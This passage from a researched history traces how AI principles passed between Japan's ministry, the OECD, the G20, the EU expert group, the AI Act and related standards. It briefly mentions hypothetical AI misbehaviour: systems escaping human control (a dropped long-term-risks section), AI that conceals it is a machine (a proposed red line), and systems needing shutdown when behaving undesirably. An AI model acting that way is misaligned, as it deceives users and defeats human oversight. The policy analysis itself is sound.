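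In the same presentation, Nishigata credits Japan with starting the G7's discussion of AI in 2016, shows photographs from Takamatsu of the ministry's one-page proposal, and then moves straight to the OECD principles. He does not say that one led to the other, but an audience would probably infer it. MIC has been more direct about the link. The Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the programme for an OECD session in November 2019 at which a Japanese vice-minister was to present "the origin of the AI Principles at the G7 in Takamatsu". Yoichi Iida, another MIC official and the incoming chair of the OECD committee, was the moderator, and Nishigata handled the online audience.

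He easily passes the checks on access and timing, but the textual evidence is much weaker. If he had carried Japan's list into the OECD's draft, the list's more unusual features should have survived, and most did not. The OECD text does not mention "AI networking" or include a principle of user assistance. It does mention interoperability, which resembles the collaboration principle that MIC added in 2017, but that term is very common in digital policy.

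Japanese ideas did not depend on Nishigata. MIC had asked for international principles before he reached Paris, and afterwards Sudoh and Hirano could argue for them in the expert group and Japan's delegates in the committee. Nishigata probably mattered more to the process than to the wording. He knew what his ministry wanted and how the OECD's staff worked, and Japan was about to take over the G20 presidency and needed a text to present. This view of his role is an inference from his position, and his own account is modest.

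Karine Perset is easier to overlook because she did not bring a competing list of principles. She was the OECD's administrator for AI policy and gave the October 2018 presentation with Nishigata. The OECD chose her to explain at the 2019 session how the principles came about. A larger network of experts succeeded the group in 2020. According to OECD records, Perset and Nishigata set out the goals of one of the network's sessions, which Adam Murray of the US State Department chaired.

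Staff in this position can have more influence than most of the experts they serve. They invited 13 of the 55 members, presented the early outline, and stayed in place as the text moved from one body to the next. Because they are supposed to be neutral, good officials leave little record of their own influence. The October slides are valuable because they show the staff's outline at an early stage, but the experts had already spoken in September, so the slides can't establish which ideas came from the staff.

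### Are the OECD's five principles the British five?

In a 2023 reply to a doctoral student, Bryson claimed that the UK had "innovated" the same five principles as the OECD's in 2011. She acknowledged that the OECD had swapped the third and fourth, made "important improvements" such as mentioning sustainability, and replaced the rule on killing with one on human well-being. The table puts each British and Japanese principle next to its nearest OECD equivalent.

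| OECD, 2019 | British, 2010 | Japanese, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | None | None |
| 2. Human-centred values and fairness | 2. Humans are the responsible agents, and robots should comply with law and rights, including privacy | 3. Controllability; 6. Privacy; 7. Ethics |
| 3. Transparency and explainability | 4. No deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users; a robot's machine nature should be transparent | 1. Transparency |
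| 4. Robustness, security and safety | 3. Robots are products, and their makers should assure safety and security | 4. Security; 5. Safety |
| 5. Accountability | 5. It should be clear who has legal responsibility for a robot | 8. Accountability |
| None | 1. No robots designed mainly to kill or harm, except for national security | 2. User assistance |

Four of the British principles have counterparts in the OECD's list, and they appear in nearly the same order, though this could be chance. Four items can be arranged in 24 ways, and four of those either match a given list or differ from it by one swap of neighbours. If the OECD had ordered these four subjects at random, the match would have been at least this close one time in six.

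The first principles of the two texts do not match, since the British one bans most killer robots and the OECD's calls for inclusive growth. Bryson reasons that the UK could talk about weapons because it is a sovereign nation, and that the OECD made explicit what the British text had implied, that technology should serve human well-being. But a group made up mostly of academics, not the government, wrote the British text. And if a shared concern with human welfare is enough to make two principles match, almost any two lists of principles will match.

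The British and OECD principles on transparency are the most instructive pair to compare. The British principle required that people be able to tell a robot is a machine. Only one of the OECD principle's four aims, that people know when they are dealing with AI, expresses the same idea. Its aims that people be able to understand and challenge an outcome are much closer to the Japanese principle, that people should be able to explain and verify what a system does, and to IEEE's requirement that the basis of a decision be discoverable.

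The OECD's text also dropped two of the sharper British ideas. It has no rule against deceiving vulnerable users. The British also wanted a named person to be legally responsible for each robot, but the OECD asks AI actors to be accountable "based on their roles", so someone injured by a system might not be able to tell from that principle whom to sue.

The OECD added substantially to the five British principles, which do not include fairness, equality, labour rights, traceability or continuous risk management. It also made five recommendations to governments, on research funding, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and international cooperation. The British group had addressed designers and users but not governments.

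The wording of the Japanese list is slightly closer to the OECD's. It has separate headings for transparency, security, safety and accountability, and it defines security as being robust and dependable. The OECD's fourth heading, "Robustness, security and safety", joins the same ideas in the same order. This is modest evidence because all three words are common in engineering, but the British text has no match as close.

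The case for IEEE's influence on the OECD's principles is even stronger. Four of the five concerns that Robohub lists from *Ethically Aligned Design* correspond to OECD headings, including well-being, which the British principles lack. The fifth is misuse, and the OECD's safety principle covers "foreseeable use or misuse". Five matching subjects don't prove that the OECD's principles came from IEEE's, but IEEE's managing director was also in the expert group, while Bryson was not.

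British influence could still have reached the OECD through one or two intermediaries. Winfield co-chaired the committee that wrote IEEE's general principles, UNI cited the British text, and the OECD's staff quoted Bryson's definition of intelligence in early 2017, though they were using a different one by October 2018. These contacts are consistent with British influence, but none of them establishes it, and Bryson, whose account is part of the evidence, has a stake in the answer. The British group said several things before the OECD did, but it is much less likely that the OECD said them because of the British group.

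### From the OECD to the G20

At the ceremony on 22 May, a vice-minister from MIC announced that Japan, which held the G20 presidency that year, wanted to take the discussion to the G20 on the basis of the new Recommendation. MIC's minister, Masatoshi Ishida, co-chaired the meeting of G20 digital economy ministers in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. The ministers issued the "G20 AI Principles" eighteen days after the OECD had adopted its own. MIC's *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* describes this as the first agreement on AI principles in the G20. The G20 leaders welcomed the principles at Osaka later that month.

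The G20 (2019) changed only some spelling in the five principles and kept even the phrase "democratic values". Its agreement added six countries that had not signed the OECD text (China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa), raising the number of countries committed to the principles from 42 to 48.

China and Russia could accept a text written mainly by Western governments and their allies partly because of the sentence with which the ministers introduced it. It says that the G20 "supports" the five principles and "takes note of" the five recommendations, which in diplomatic language does not mean agreeing with them. The principles are addressed to AI actors or to stakeholders in general, while the recommendations call for action by governments in particular. China and Russia therefore endorsed duties that fall largely on others and only acknowledged the ones aimed at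 themselves.

In the accompanying statement, the G20 (2019) ministers said the principles were non-binding. They promised to protect privacy "consistent with applicable frameworks", which lets each country cite its own laws. They also left out the OECD's definitions and its instruction to monitor progress, so nobody would report on whether governments had kept their commitments.

The G20 text does not define "democratic values", so the phrase was less of an obstacle than it might seem. The Chinese Communist Party lists democracy and the rule of law among its "core socialist values". A government that reads the phrase in its own way can sign without conceding anything. Objecting would have meant a public quarrel with the Japanese hosts over a non-binding document.

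Familiarity may have helped Russia, which had two nominees in the expert group. China had none, but the programme for the OECD's November 2019 session includes a speaker from China's internet administration on the G20 principles. Participants also discussed the use of AI for authoritarian purposes, so the common text had not settled the argument over how AI was used in practice.

A comparison with the OECD's own text supports this explanation. Non-members can adhere to the full Recommendation, which includes advice to governments and monitoring, but neither China nor Russia had done so by December 2023.

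Individual experts' influence on the G20's decision is hard to find. The text was already finished, and its adoption depended on which country held the presidency. Japan did influence the statement accompanying the principles, which praises "Society 5.0" as a vision of a human-centred future. That slogan came from the Cabinet Office, MIC's domestic rival. MIC, which had worked on AI principles since 2016, got its international agreement, but with the OECD's list in place of its own.

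### The 2024 revision

The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the Council revised the rest of the Recommendation on 3 May 2024. Delegates and staff had a much larger role in the review than outside experts did. It was prepared by a permanent working party on AI governance, which the OECD's digital policy committee had created in 2022. Nishigata, by then back at MIC, was one of its vice-chairs. In December 2023 delegates received a questionnaire on how the principles were working. Some of its questions came from one that the G7 had used for its talks on generative AI, so ideas were now moving from the G7 to the OECD through an established channel.

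The five principles kept their places, but their content changed:

- Safety now includes mechanisms to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.
- Respect for rights now extends to addressing misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while protecting free expression.
- Traceability and risk management moved from the safety principle to accountability, and cover cooperation with suppliers and users.
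- The first principle names environmental sustainability.

The first of these changes brought the OECD closer to the controllability principle that Japan had proposed in 2016, but it is not clear evidence of the Japanese advisers' influence. The OECD said it made the revision in response to developments in technology and policy, above all generative AI, and by 2024 the idea that people should be able to switch a system off had support without Japan promoting it.

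The revision made the transparency principle broader but also weaker. AI actors should now explain a system's capabilities and limitations, and describe the sources of its data. But they are now expected to explain plainly how it reached an output only "where feasible and useful", a qualification absent from the 2019 text. The OECD and G20 texts, identical in 2019, no longer match because the G20's annex of that year has the older wording.

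The number of adherents has grown slowly. By December 2023 there were 46, made up of the OECD's 38 members, which now included Colombia and Costa Rica, and eight non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine). In its overview of the principles, the OECD counts 47. The Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Saudi Arabia had become one of ten non-members to adopt the text, which would bring the total to 48.

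## From 2018: European guidelines and the law that followed

While the OECD's experts were travelling between Paris, Massachusetts and Dubai, a second group was writing AI principles for the European Commission. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), the Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI on 14 June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The Commission wanted the group to write ethics guidelines, advise on AI policy and help it reach the public. The group released its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, six weeks before the OECD Council adopted its Recommendation and five years before the EU had an AI statute.

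### AI4People's five principles

Some of the group's members had already written a set of principles for AI4People, a project that the European institute Atomium launched in February 2018. The project's scientific committee had 12 experts under Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) collected 47 principles from six earlier documents, including the second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and a House of Lords report.

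Floridi and colleagues found that most of the 47 principles fitted under four headings from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, "explicability", which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. They added it because a small fraction of humanity designs systems that affect nearly everyone else. Unless outsiders can understand those systems and hold somebody to account, they cannot tell whether the other four principles are being followed. Floridi and colleagues also worried that people might use AI too little, and cited the backlash against genetically modified crops as a warning, as the British research councils had in 2010.

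Four of the 12 also sat on the Commission's group: Floridi, the roboticist Raja Chatila, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Chatila also chaired IEEE's ethics initiative. A fifth committee member, Robert Madelin, had once run the Commission department that later chose the group's 52 members.

The Commission's group issued the first draft of its guidelines in December 2018, about three weeks after the AI4People article appeared. The draft contained the article's five principles in the same order. The final version kept four and turned them into seven requirements for people who build and use AI.

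| AI4People, November 2018 | Expert group's principle, April 2019 | Nearest of the seven requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | None | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance |
| Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Justice | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
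| Explicability | Explicability | Transparency; accountability |

This is one of the clearest cases of borrowing in this history. Four people had access, the dates fit, and few drafters would have chosen the word "explicability" independently, since most people in the field write "explainability" or "transparency". But AI4People itself summarized other people's principles, so without it the guidelines would probably have covered the same subjects under different headings.

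### Were the 52 an epistemic community?

Palladino, in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, tested whether the group met Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Nineteen of its members served as individuals, 30 represented organisations such as companies and universities, one represented small technology firms, and two came from EU bodies.

Palladino collected the members' CVs and linked any two who had belonged to the same organisation. Twenty-nine of them formed one connected network, with many of the links running through IEEE, IBM or European institutions. Another seven, all from private companies, formed a separate network. The remaining 16, most commonly from civil-society groups, had no link to anyone else.

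Palladino next compared what the members believed, finding articles, reports and public statements for 40 of the 52 and coding the ideas in them by hand. Twenty-eight of the 40 had written that AI brings both potential and risks, 25 wanted it to be "human-centric", 23 mentioned transparency and 22 human or fundamental rights. The only clear disagreement was about regulation. Business members warned against heavy rules, while civil-society members wanted new legislation. Palladino concluded that the group had brought together an epistemic community committed to fundamental rights, and that this community had influenced the Commission.

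The data support a weaker conclusion. Almost anyone would agree that AI has both potential and risks, and 22 out of 40 is a bare majority. Some of the texts date from after the group had started work, so they may reflect its discussions rather than members' earlier beliefs. Others were organisations' position papers, which the members may not have written. More seriously, Haas's experts share a view of which remedy will work, and these members split over regulation. The CVs suggest that a smaller community of engineers and academics, many of whom knew each other from IEEE, worked inside a larger group of representatives.

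Palladino's evidence of influence has a similar problem. More than 12 national and international policy documents cited the guidelines by 2020, but most were national strategies that the Commission had encouraged governments to write. IBM, SAP and AXA also endorsed or cited the guidelines, and all three had people in the group. Palladino could not trace how members had persuaded one another, because the Commission did not publish meeting transcripts.

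### How the red lines disappeared

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of only four ethicists in the group, has described those meetings in public. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

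According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to have the term removed. The final text does not use the words "red lines" or "non-negotiable" and instead discusses "tensions" between principles. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), which retells the episode, adds that the industry representatives had wanted a "positive vision". Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

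There is good evidence that the red lines disappeared. In slides for a seminar at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, three weeks before the guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) wrote that no non-negotiable red lines were left. The mathematician Olle Häggström had helped him prepare text for the guidelines, and Häggström (2019) confirms in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that this text did not reach the final version. The evidence about who removed the red lines is weaker, because Metzinger, Pachl and Häggström were all disappointed with the result and there are no public minutes to check their accounts against.

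The group's composition makes the story plausible. Metzinger counted 23 members from companies, and Klöver and Fanta reach 26, exactly half the group, by adding the lobby associations. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* therefore slightly overstates the imbalance when it refers to a majority of business representatives. Industry did not need a majority, however, because the group was aiming for consensus. But industry was not united, since Metzinger's partner in drafting the red lines worked for a company.

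Industry did not cause all of Metzinger's defeats. He and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in, and the section shrank to a footnote. If that is right, these two AI4People members influenced what the guidelines left out as well as the names of the principles in them.

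Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies and politicians hold ethical debates to delay or replace regulation. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also as the best in the world on the subject.

The group partly answered him in June 2019, when it published a second report with policy and investment recommendations. Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* (2019) counts 33 proposed actions. The report used the term "red lines", which the guidelines had left out, and called for a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) suggests that this might quiet some of the talk of ethics washing, but still finds the omission from the guidelines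 significant.

The recommendations also had critics. Access Now, a digital-rights group whose employee Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the expert group, thought they fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights. By contrast, Chivot (2019), in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, complained that the expert group had dwelt on ethics and missed a chance to reform data-protection law.

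In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, the legal scholar Michael Veale (2020) found significant deficits in how the group framed the problem, whom it represented and what expertise it had. He also argued that the group failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the digital economy. A company might follow all seven requirements when it builds a hiring tool, for example, and still depend entirely on another firm's data and computers. No requirement for individual systems would change that. Adding more ethicists would have met this objection only if some had wanted to discuss market power.

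### Members in common with the OECD

Two people, Nozha Boujemaa and Robert Kroplewski, belonged to both the EU and the OECD expert groups. Boujemaa co-led the OECD's lifecycle subgroup and chaired the EU working group that drafted the ethics guidelines. Kroplewski represented Poland's digital minister at the OECD. The EU group met to revise its draft five days after the OECD's experts finished in Dubai.

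The OECD's membership list also includes two Commission officials, Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger, so the Commission knew what was happening in Paris while it was running its own group in Brussels. IBM and the Canadian company Element AI had different employees in each group.

The EU and OECD texts both describe their aim as "trustworthy AI" and join robustness and safety under one heading. But the EU group had published its draft for consultation in December 2018, so any of the OECD's experts could have read it without help from Boujemaa or the Commission. The OECD also did not adopt the EU text's most distinctive word, "explicability", and called its third principle "Transparency and explainability" instead. None of the four AI4People members on the EU group was among the OECD's 55 experts.

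### From requirements to product safety

The guidelines described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but covered only ethics and robustness. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. *The European Union's AI Act* calls this shift away from non-binding ethics codes a "legal turn" and attributes it partly to alarm about voter manipulation.

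The Commission began with a White Paper, a discussion document, in February 2020. Palladino reports that the Commission concluded existing law already covered most of the seven requirements. It suggested new duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* noted that the expert group's second report had also favoured regulation according to risk. EU product law, however, had worked in a similar way for decades. Metzinger and another philosopher from the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

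The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha and colleagues, 2021) described the proposal as an attempt to address the "lawful" part that the guidelines had set aside. Nathalie Smuha had coordinated the expert group for the Commission, and her co-author Karen Yeung had been one of its 52 members, so some of the proposal's best-informed critics had worked on the guidelines.

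The final Act, which the EU signed in June 2024, turns most of the seven requirements into duties for high-risk systems.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A design that lets people oversee the system and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management; suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
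| Privacy and data governance | Standards for training and test data; privacy stays mostly with data-protection law |
| Transparency | Instructions for the organisation using the system, automatic logs and technical documentation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data; some users must assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Nothing binding; the Act encourages voluntary codes |
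| Accountability | A quality-management system, with fines for breaches |

The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act would have asked everyone it covered to make their best efforts to follow six of the seven principles, all except accountability, for every AI system, whatever the risk. Governments did not accept this. All seven now appear in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties.

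The system for enforcing the requirements came from product safety law, and the ethicists had little to do with it. The EU regulates toys, lifts and medical devices by writing broad safety requirements into law and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. The manufacturer checks that the product meets the requirements, sometimes with an outside inspector, and attaches a CE mark before selling it. National authorities monitor the market and can order dangerous products withdrawn from sale.

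The AI Act applies this method to software. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. It also counts if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, with exceptions for minor tasks. For most of the listed uses, the company that built the system assesses it without an outside inspector.

Product law has the advantage of specifying exactly who must do what before a sale, but it treats the people affected by a system somewhat like bystanders. The guidelines had addressed developers, users and society at large, and recommended that people be able to demand an explanation of decisions that seriously affect their lives. The Act includes a right to an explanation of some decisions, but most of its transparency duties require the company that makes a system to inform the organisation that buys it, for example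 through an instruction manual that a rejected job applicant will never see.

The Act reflects the red lines more fully than the guidelines did. It bans social scoring, which Metzinger's list had called citizen scoring. It also bans the police from using facial recognition to identify people in public in real time, with exceptions such as searches for missing persons. Systems that talk to people must generally disclose that they are machines, a milder rule than a ban on AI in disguise. The Act does not cover military systems, including autonomous weapons.

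Metzinger's list may have helped, since the group's second report revived part of it. But members of the European Parliament and human-rights campaigners also pushed for these bans, and newspapers had been reporting on Chinese social scoring for years. His charge of ethics washing now looks too strong, at least as a prediction. The EU adopted binding law five years after the guidelines, although much of it does not yet apply.

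### What applies in December 2026

The bans have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. But the EU postponed the high-risk rules earlier in 2026, when it amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

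| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus; transparency duties for certain generative systems already on the market |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for testing AI |
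| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk requirements, the part of the Act that owes most to the guidelines, do not apply yet, mainly because the standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally listed for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed a deadline of April 2025 and then another in August. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, with the rest still in development. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and was relying on a code of practice.

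Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus gained time without fixing the Act, which she thinks demands too much of high-risk systems. A supporter of strict rules could be equally unhappy with the delay. Committees of engineers are now deciding what "robustness" or "human oversight" means in practice, and few of the ethicists who put those words into the guidelines are involved.

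### One definition in four bodies

The expert group also defined AI systems as "software (and possibly also hardware) systems designed by humans" that pursue a complex goal. The EU did not use this definition in the Act and instead based its own mostly on the OECD's.

The wording began in the OECD subgroup that Marko Grobelnik and Javier Juárez Mojica led. The table shows how its main phrases changed.

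| Text | What it is | Objectives | Outputs | What it influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "machine-based system" | "human-defined objectives" | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "real or virtual environments" |
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | "software" | "human-defined objectives" | "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "the environments they interact with" |
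| European Parliament, June 2023 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| OECD, November 2023 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Council of Europe convention, May 2024 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" |
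| AI Act, June 2024 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" |

The last three texts also share the phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which separate groups of drafters would not have written by accident. The convention also copies the OECD's second sentence, on how systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The only differences are tiny, such as that a system's outputs "can" influence environments in the OECD's definition and the Act, but "may" do so in the convention.

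The drafters also acknowledged the borrowing, which is direct evidence of a kind missing from nearly every other link in this history. The explanatory report on the convention states that the drafters took the definition from the OECD's revised text, and it praises the work of the OECD and its experts. A recital in the AI Act says the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI".

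Without the OECD's text, the EU and the Council of Europe would very likely have ended up with different definitions, because each had already drafted its own. The Commission's proposal tied the definition to a list of techniques in an annex. An early draft of the Council of Europe's convention, from January 2023, referred to algorithmic systems that carry out functions commonly associated with human intelligence.

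Copying went both ways, though. The European Parliament used "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" five months before the OECD Council approved them, and the Commission's proposal had included "content" in 2021. OECD delegates were already discussing a revision by then, and the Commission and many EU governments took part in both negotiations, so drafts could easily pass between them. Published texts cannot show who wrote each phrase first.

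The Act describes a system as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase the OECD used in 2019 and replaced in 2023. This helps to date the borrowing, since the EU's negotiators evidently took the 2023 definition and kept part of the 2019 one.

Grobelnik, Juárez Mojica and their subgroup created the basic design of the OECD's definition. The longer description in the experts' 2019 report also mentioned inputs and inference, which the OECD left out of its short definition that year and restored in 2023. But officials made the later changes. The most important was removing "human-defined", because a system can acquire objectives in training that nobody wrote down.

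The definition was probably adopted so widely because it imposes no duty by itself, and because companies that sell in several markets want a single definition. In a Recommendation, its wording did not bind governments, but in a statute it determines who must comply, so a single word can now affect whether a company faces a fine. In February 2025, the Commission published guidelines that split the definition into seven elements and explained, for instance, why some basic data processing does not count as inference.

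### ISO's committee

ISO and the IEC run a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42. Its chair, Wael Diab, and another ISO expert, Grigory Marshalko, contributed to the OECD's subgroups in 2018 and 2019. In 2022 ISO and the IEC published their own definition of an AI system in ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary for the field. It defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that generates "content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for "a given set of human-defined objectives".

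The last phrase exactly matches the OECD's 2019 wording. Diab may have brought it to the OECD from his committee's early drafts, or taken it from the OECD to the committee, or had nothing to do with it. The OECD published first, which suggests it was the source, but ISO standards take years to write and the committee was already at work in 2018. The list of outputs is closer to the Commission's 2021 proposal than to the OECD's text, because it includes "content", as the proposal does.

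When the OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, ISO's published vocabulary kept the old wording on objectives. The European standards bodies had adopted that vocabulary, so engineers in Europe now work with a standard and a statute that define the term differently.

SC 42 has more influence on how companies manage AI. Its ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Following an ISO standard does not create a presumption of compliance with EU law. The European standards bodies wrote their own quality-management standard for the Act, partly because ISO's covers risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Diab's committee can supply terms and methods, but the Commission decides whether they meet the law's requirements.

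### The convention

The Council of Europe's convention stayed closer in form to the ethics guidelines than the AI Act did, with a chapter of principles rather than product requirements. The principles are human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Nearly all of them have a counterpart in the guidelines' seven requirements. But these ideas are common in human-rights law, so the similarity is weak evidence that the Commission's group influenced the convention.

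The EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024. The convention shares the AI Act's definition of an AI system because both borrowed it from the OECD, but it contains no CE marks, product checks or fines. Von der Leyen's announcement when the EU signed, reported by Eunews, that the Act was going "global" was therefore an exaggeration. Each party must put the convention's principles into effect through its own laws and report on how it has done so. The convention lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence.

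Support for the Council of Europe's AI convention has grown slowly. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reports that 16 countries and the EU had signed after the first year. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Signatories from outside the Council include Canada, Israel and Japan.

The EU's ratification was still the only one on record in October, so the convention is not in force. Signatories should not act in ways that would defeat its purpose, but they do not yet have to carry out its duties. Because the EU joined on behalf of its 27 states, the three ratifications that the convention needs from Council of Europe members will probably have to come from European signatories outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Norway or Ukraine.

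## 2019 to 2023: How far principles converged worldwide

The OECD, G20 and EU texts came from bodies that shared members, staff and drafts, so their resemblance is unsurprising. But many companies, charities, ministries and universities also published AI principles in these years, and most had nobody in either expert group. If their principles are much the same too, the advisers in those groups are less likely to be the reason.

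### Counting principles

The best-known comparison is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). The three researchers, from a health-ethics laboratory at ETH Zurich, had no complete catalogue to sample from, so they started with four web pages of links, searched Google, and followed up references in the documents they found, adding new documents until 23 April 2019. They collected 84 documents, all in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then sorted the 1,180 tags that concerned ethics into 11 principles.

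Five principles appeared in more than half of the 84 documents: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all of them. Only 13 documents mentioned dignity, and six mentioned solidarity.

The OECD Council adopted its Recommendation a month after the search ended, so the Recommendation cannot have caused this agreement. Earlier texts in the sample could have caused it, including the British principles, Japan's draft guidelines, UNI Global Union's ten principles and two versions of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*.

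The 84 documents were not fully independent of one another. The AI Now Institute wrote three of them, and IBM, Intel and Microsoft wrote two each. Seventeen were found by following up references, a method that favours documents whose writers had read one another. The 84 also include the AI4People article by Floridi and colleagues, which summarised six earlier texts. Effy Vayena co-wrote that article, so one of the people measuring the agreement among the documents had also contributed to that agreement.

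Later surveys used different samples. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) compared 200 documents from 37 countries, written in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. The team divided the documents among its members, coded them against a list of principles taken from earlier surveys, and had one member check all the results. The revised list had 17 principles, including some the team added, such as labour rights and truthfulness. Starting from the earlier lists made it easier to find the same principles again.

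Two smaller surveys also examined AI principles. Thilo Hagendorff picked 21 documents that seemed important internationally. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020) compared 36 documents from several kinds of institution, including some from Latin America, and grouped the principles by theme.

| Survey | Documents | Share that mention the leading principles |
|---|---|---|
| Jobin, Ienca and Vayena | 84 | Transparency 87%, fairness 81%, non-maleficence 71%, responsibility 71%, privacy 56% |
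| Hagendorff | 21 | Accountability 77%, privacy 77%, justice 77%, transparency 68% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Fairness 100%, privacy 97%, accountability 97%, transparency 94% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Privacy about 69%, judging by the 137 descriptions of it that they collected |

Privacy appears in 56% of the documents in one survey and 97% of those in another from nearly the same period. The gap must come largely from how the researchers chose and coded the documents. The surveys are good evidence that a handful of themes were common, but not of exactly how common each one was or which came first.

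### Whose principles the surveys counted

The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents in the first survey. China produced none, and neither did any individual African or South American country. Corrêa and colleagues searched more widely, but 132 of their 200 documents still came from Europe and North America, compared with seven from Latin America, one from Africa and one from India.

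Some of this gap comes from how the teams searched. None of them searched in Chinese or Arabic, and a country may have rules without having anything called "AI principles". Corrêa and colleagues cite a review by Kiemde and Kora, who found that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data-protection laws. But language cannot explain the whole gap, since many African and Indian officials write in English. Most of the people who wrote the early lists worked in rich countries, so their agreement is weak evidence of what anyone else would have chosen.

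### China's two sets of principles

China is a useful test because it had no member in the OECD's expert group and no document among the 84. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, finds three government-backed documents on AI ethics there, from a Beijing research institute, an industry alliance and the science ministry. All three contain the five common themes. They also share two principles of their own: diversity and inclusion, and openness and sharing.

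Yi Zeng was the lead author of the research institute's *Beijing AI Principles*, published in May 2019, days after the OECD adopted its own. Xue Lan, who directs the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, chaired the national committee that drafted the ministry's principles, published in June.

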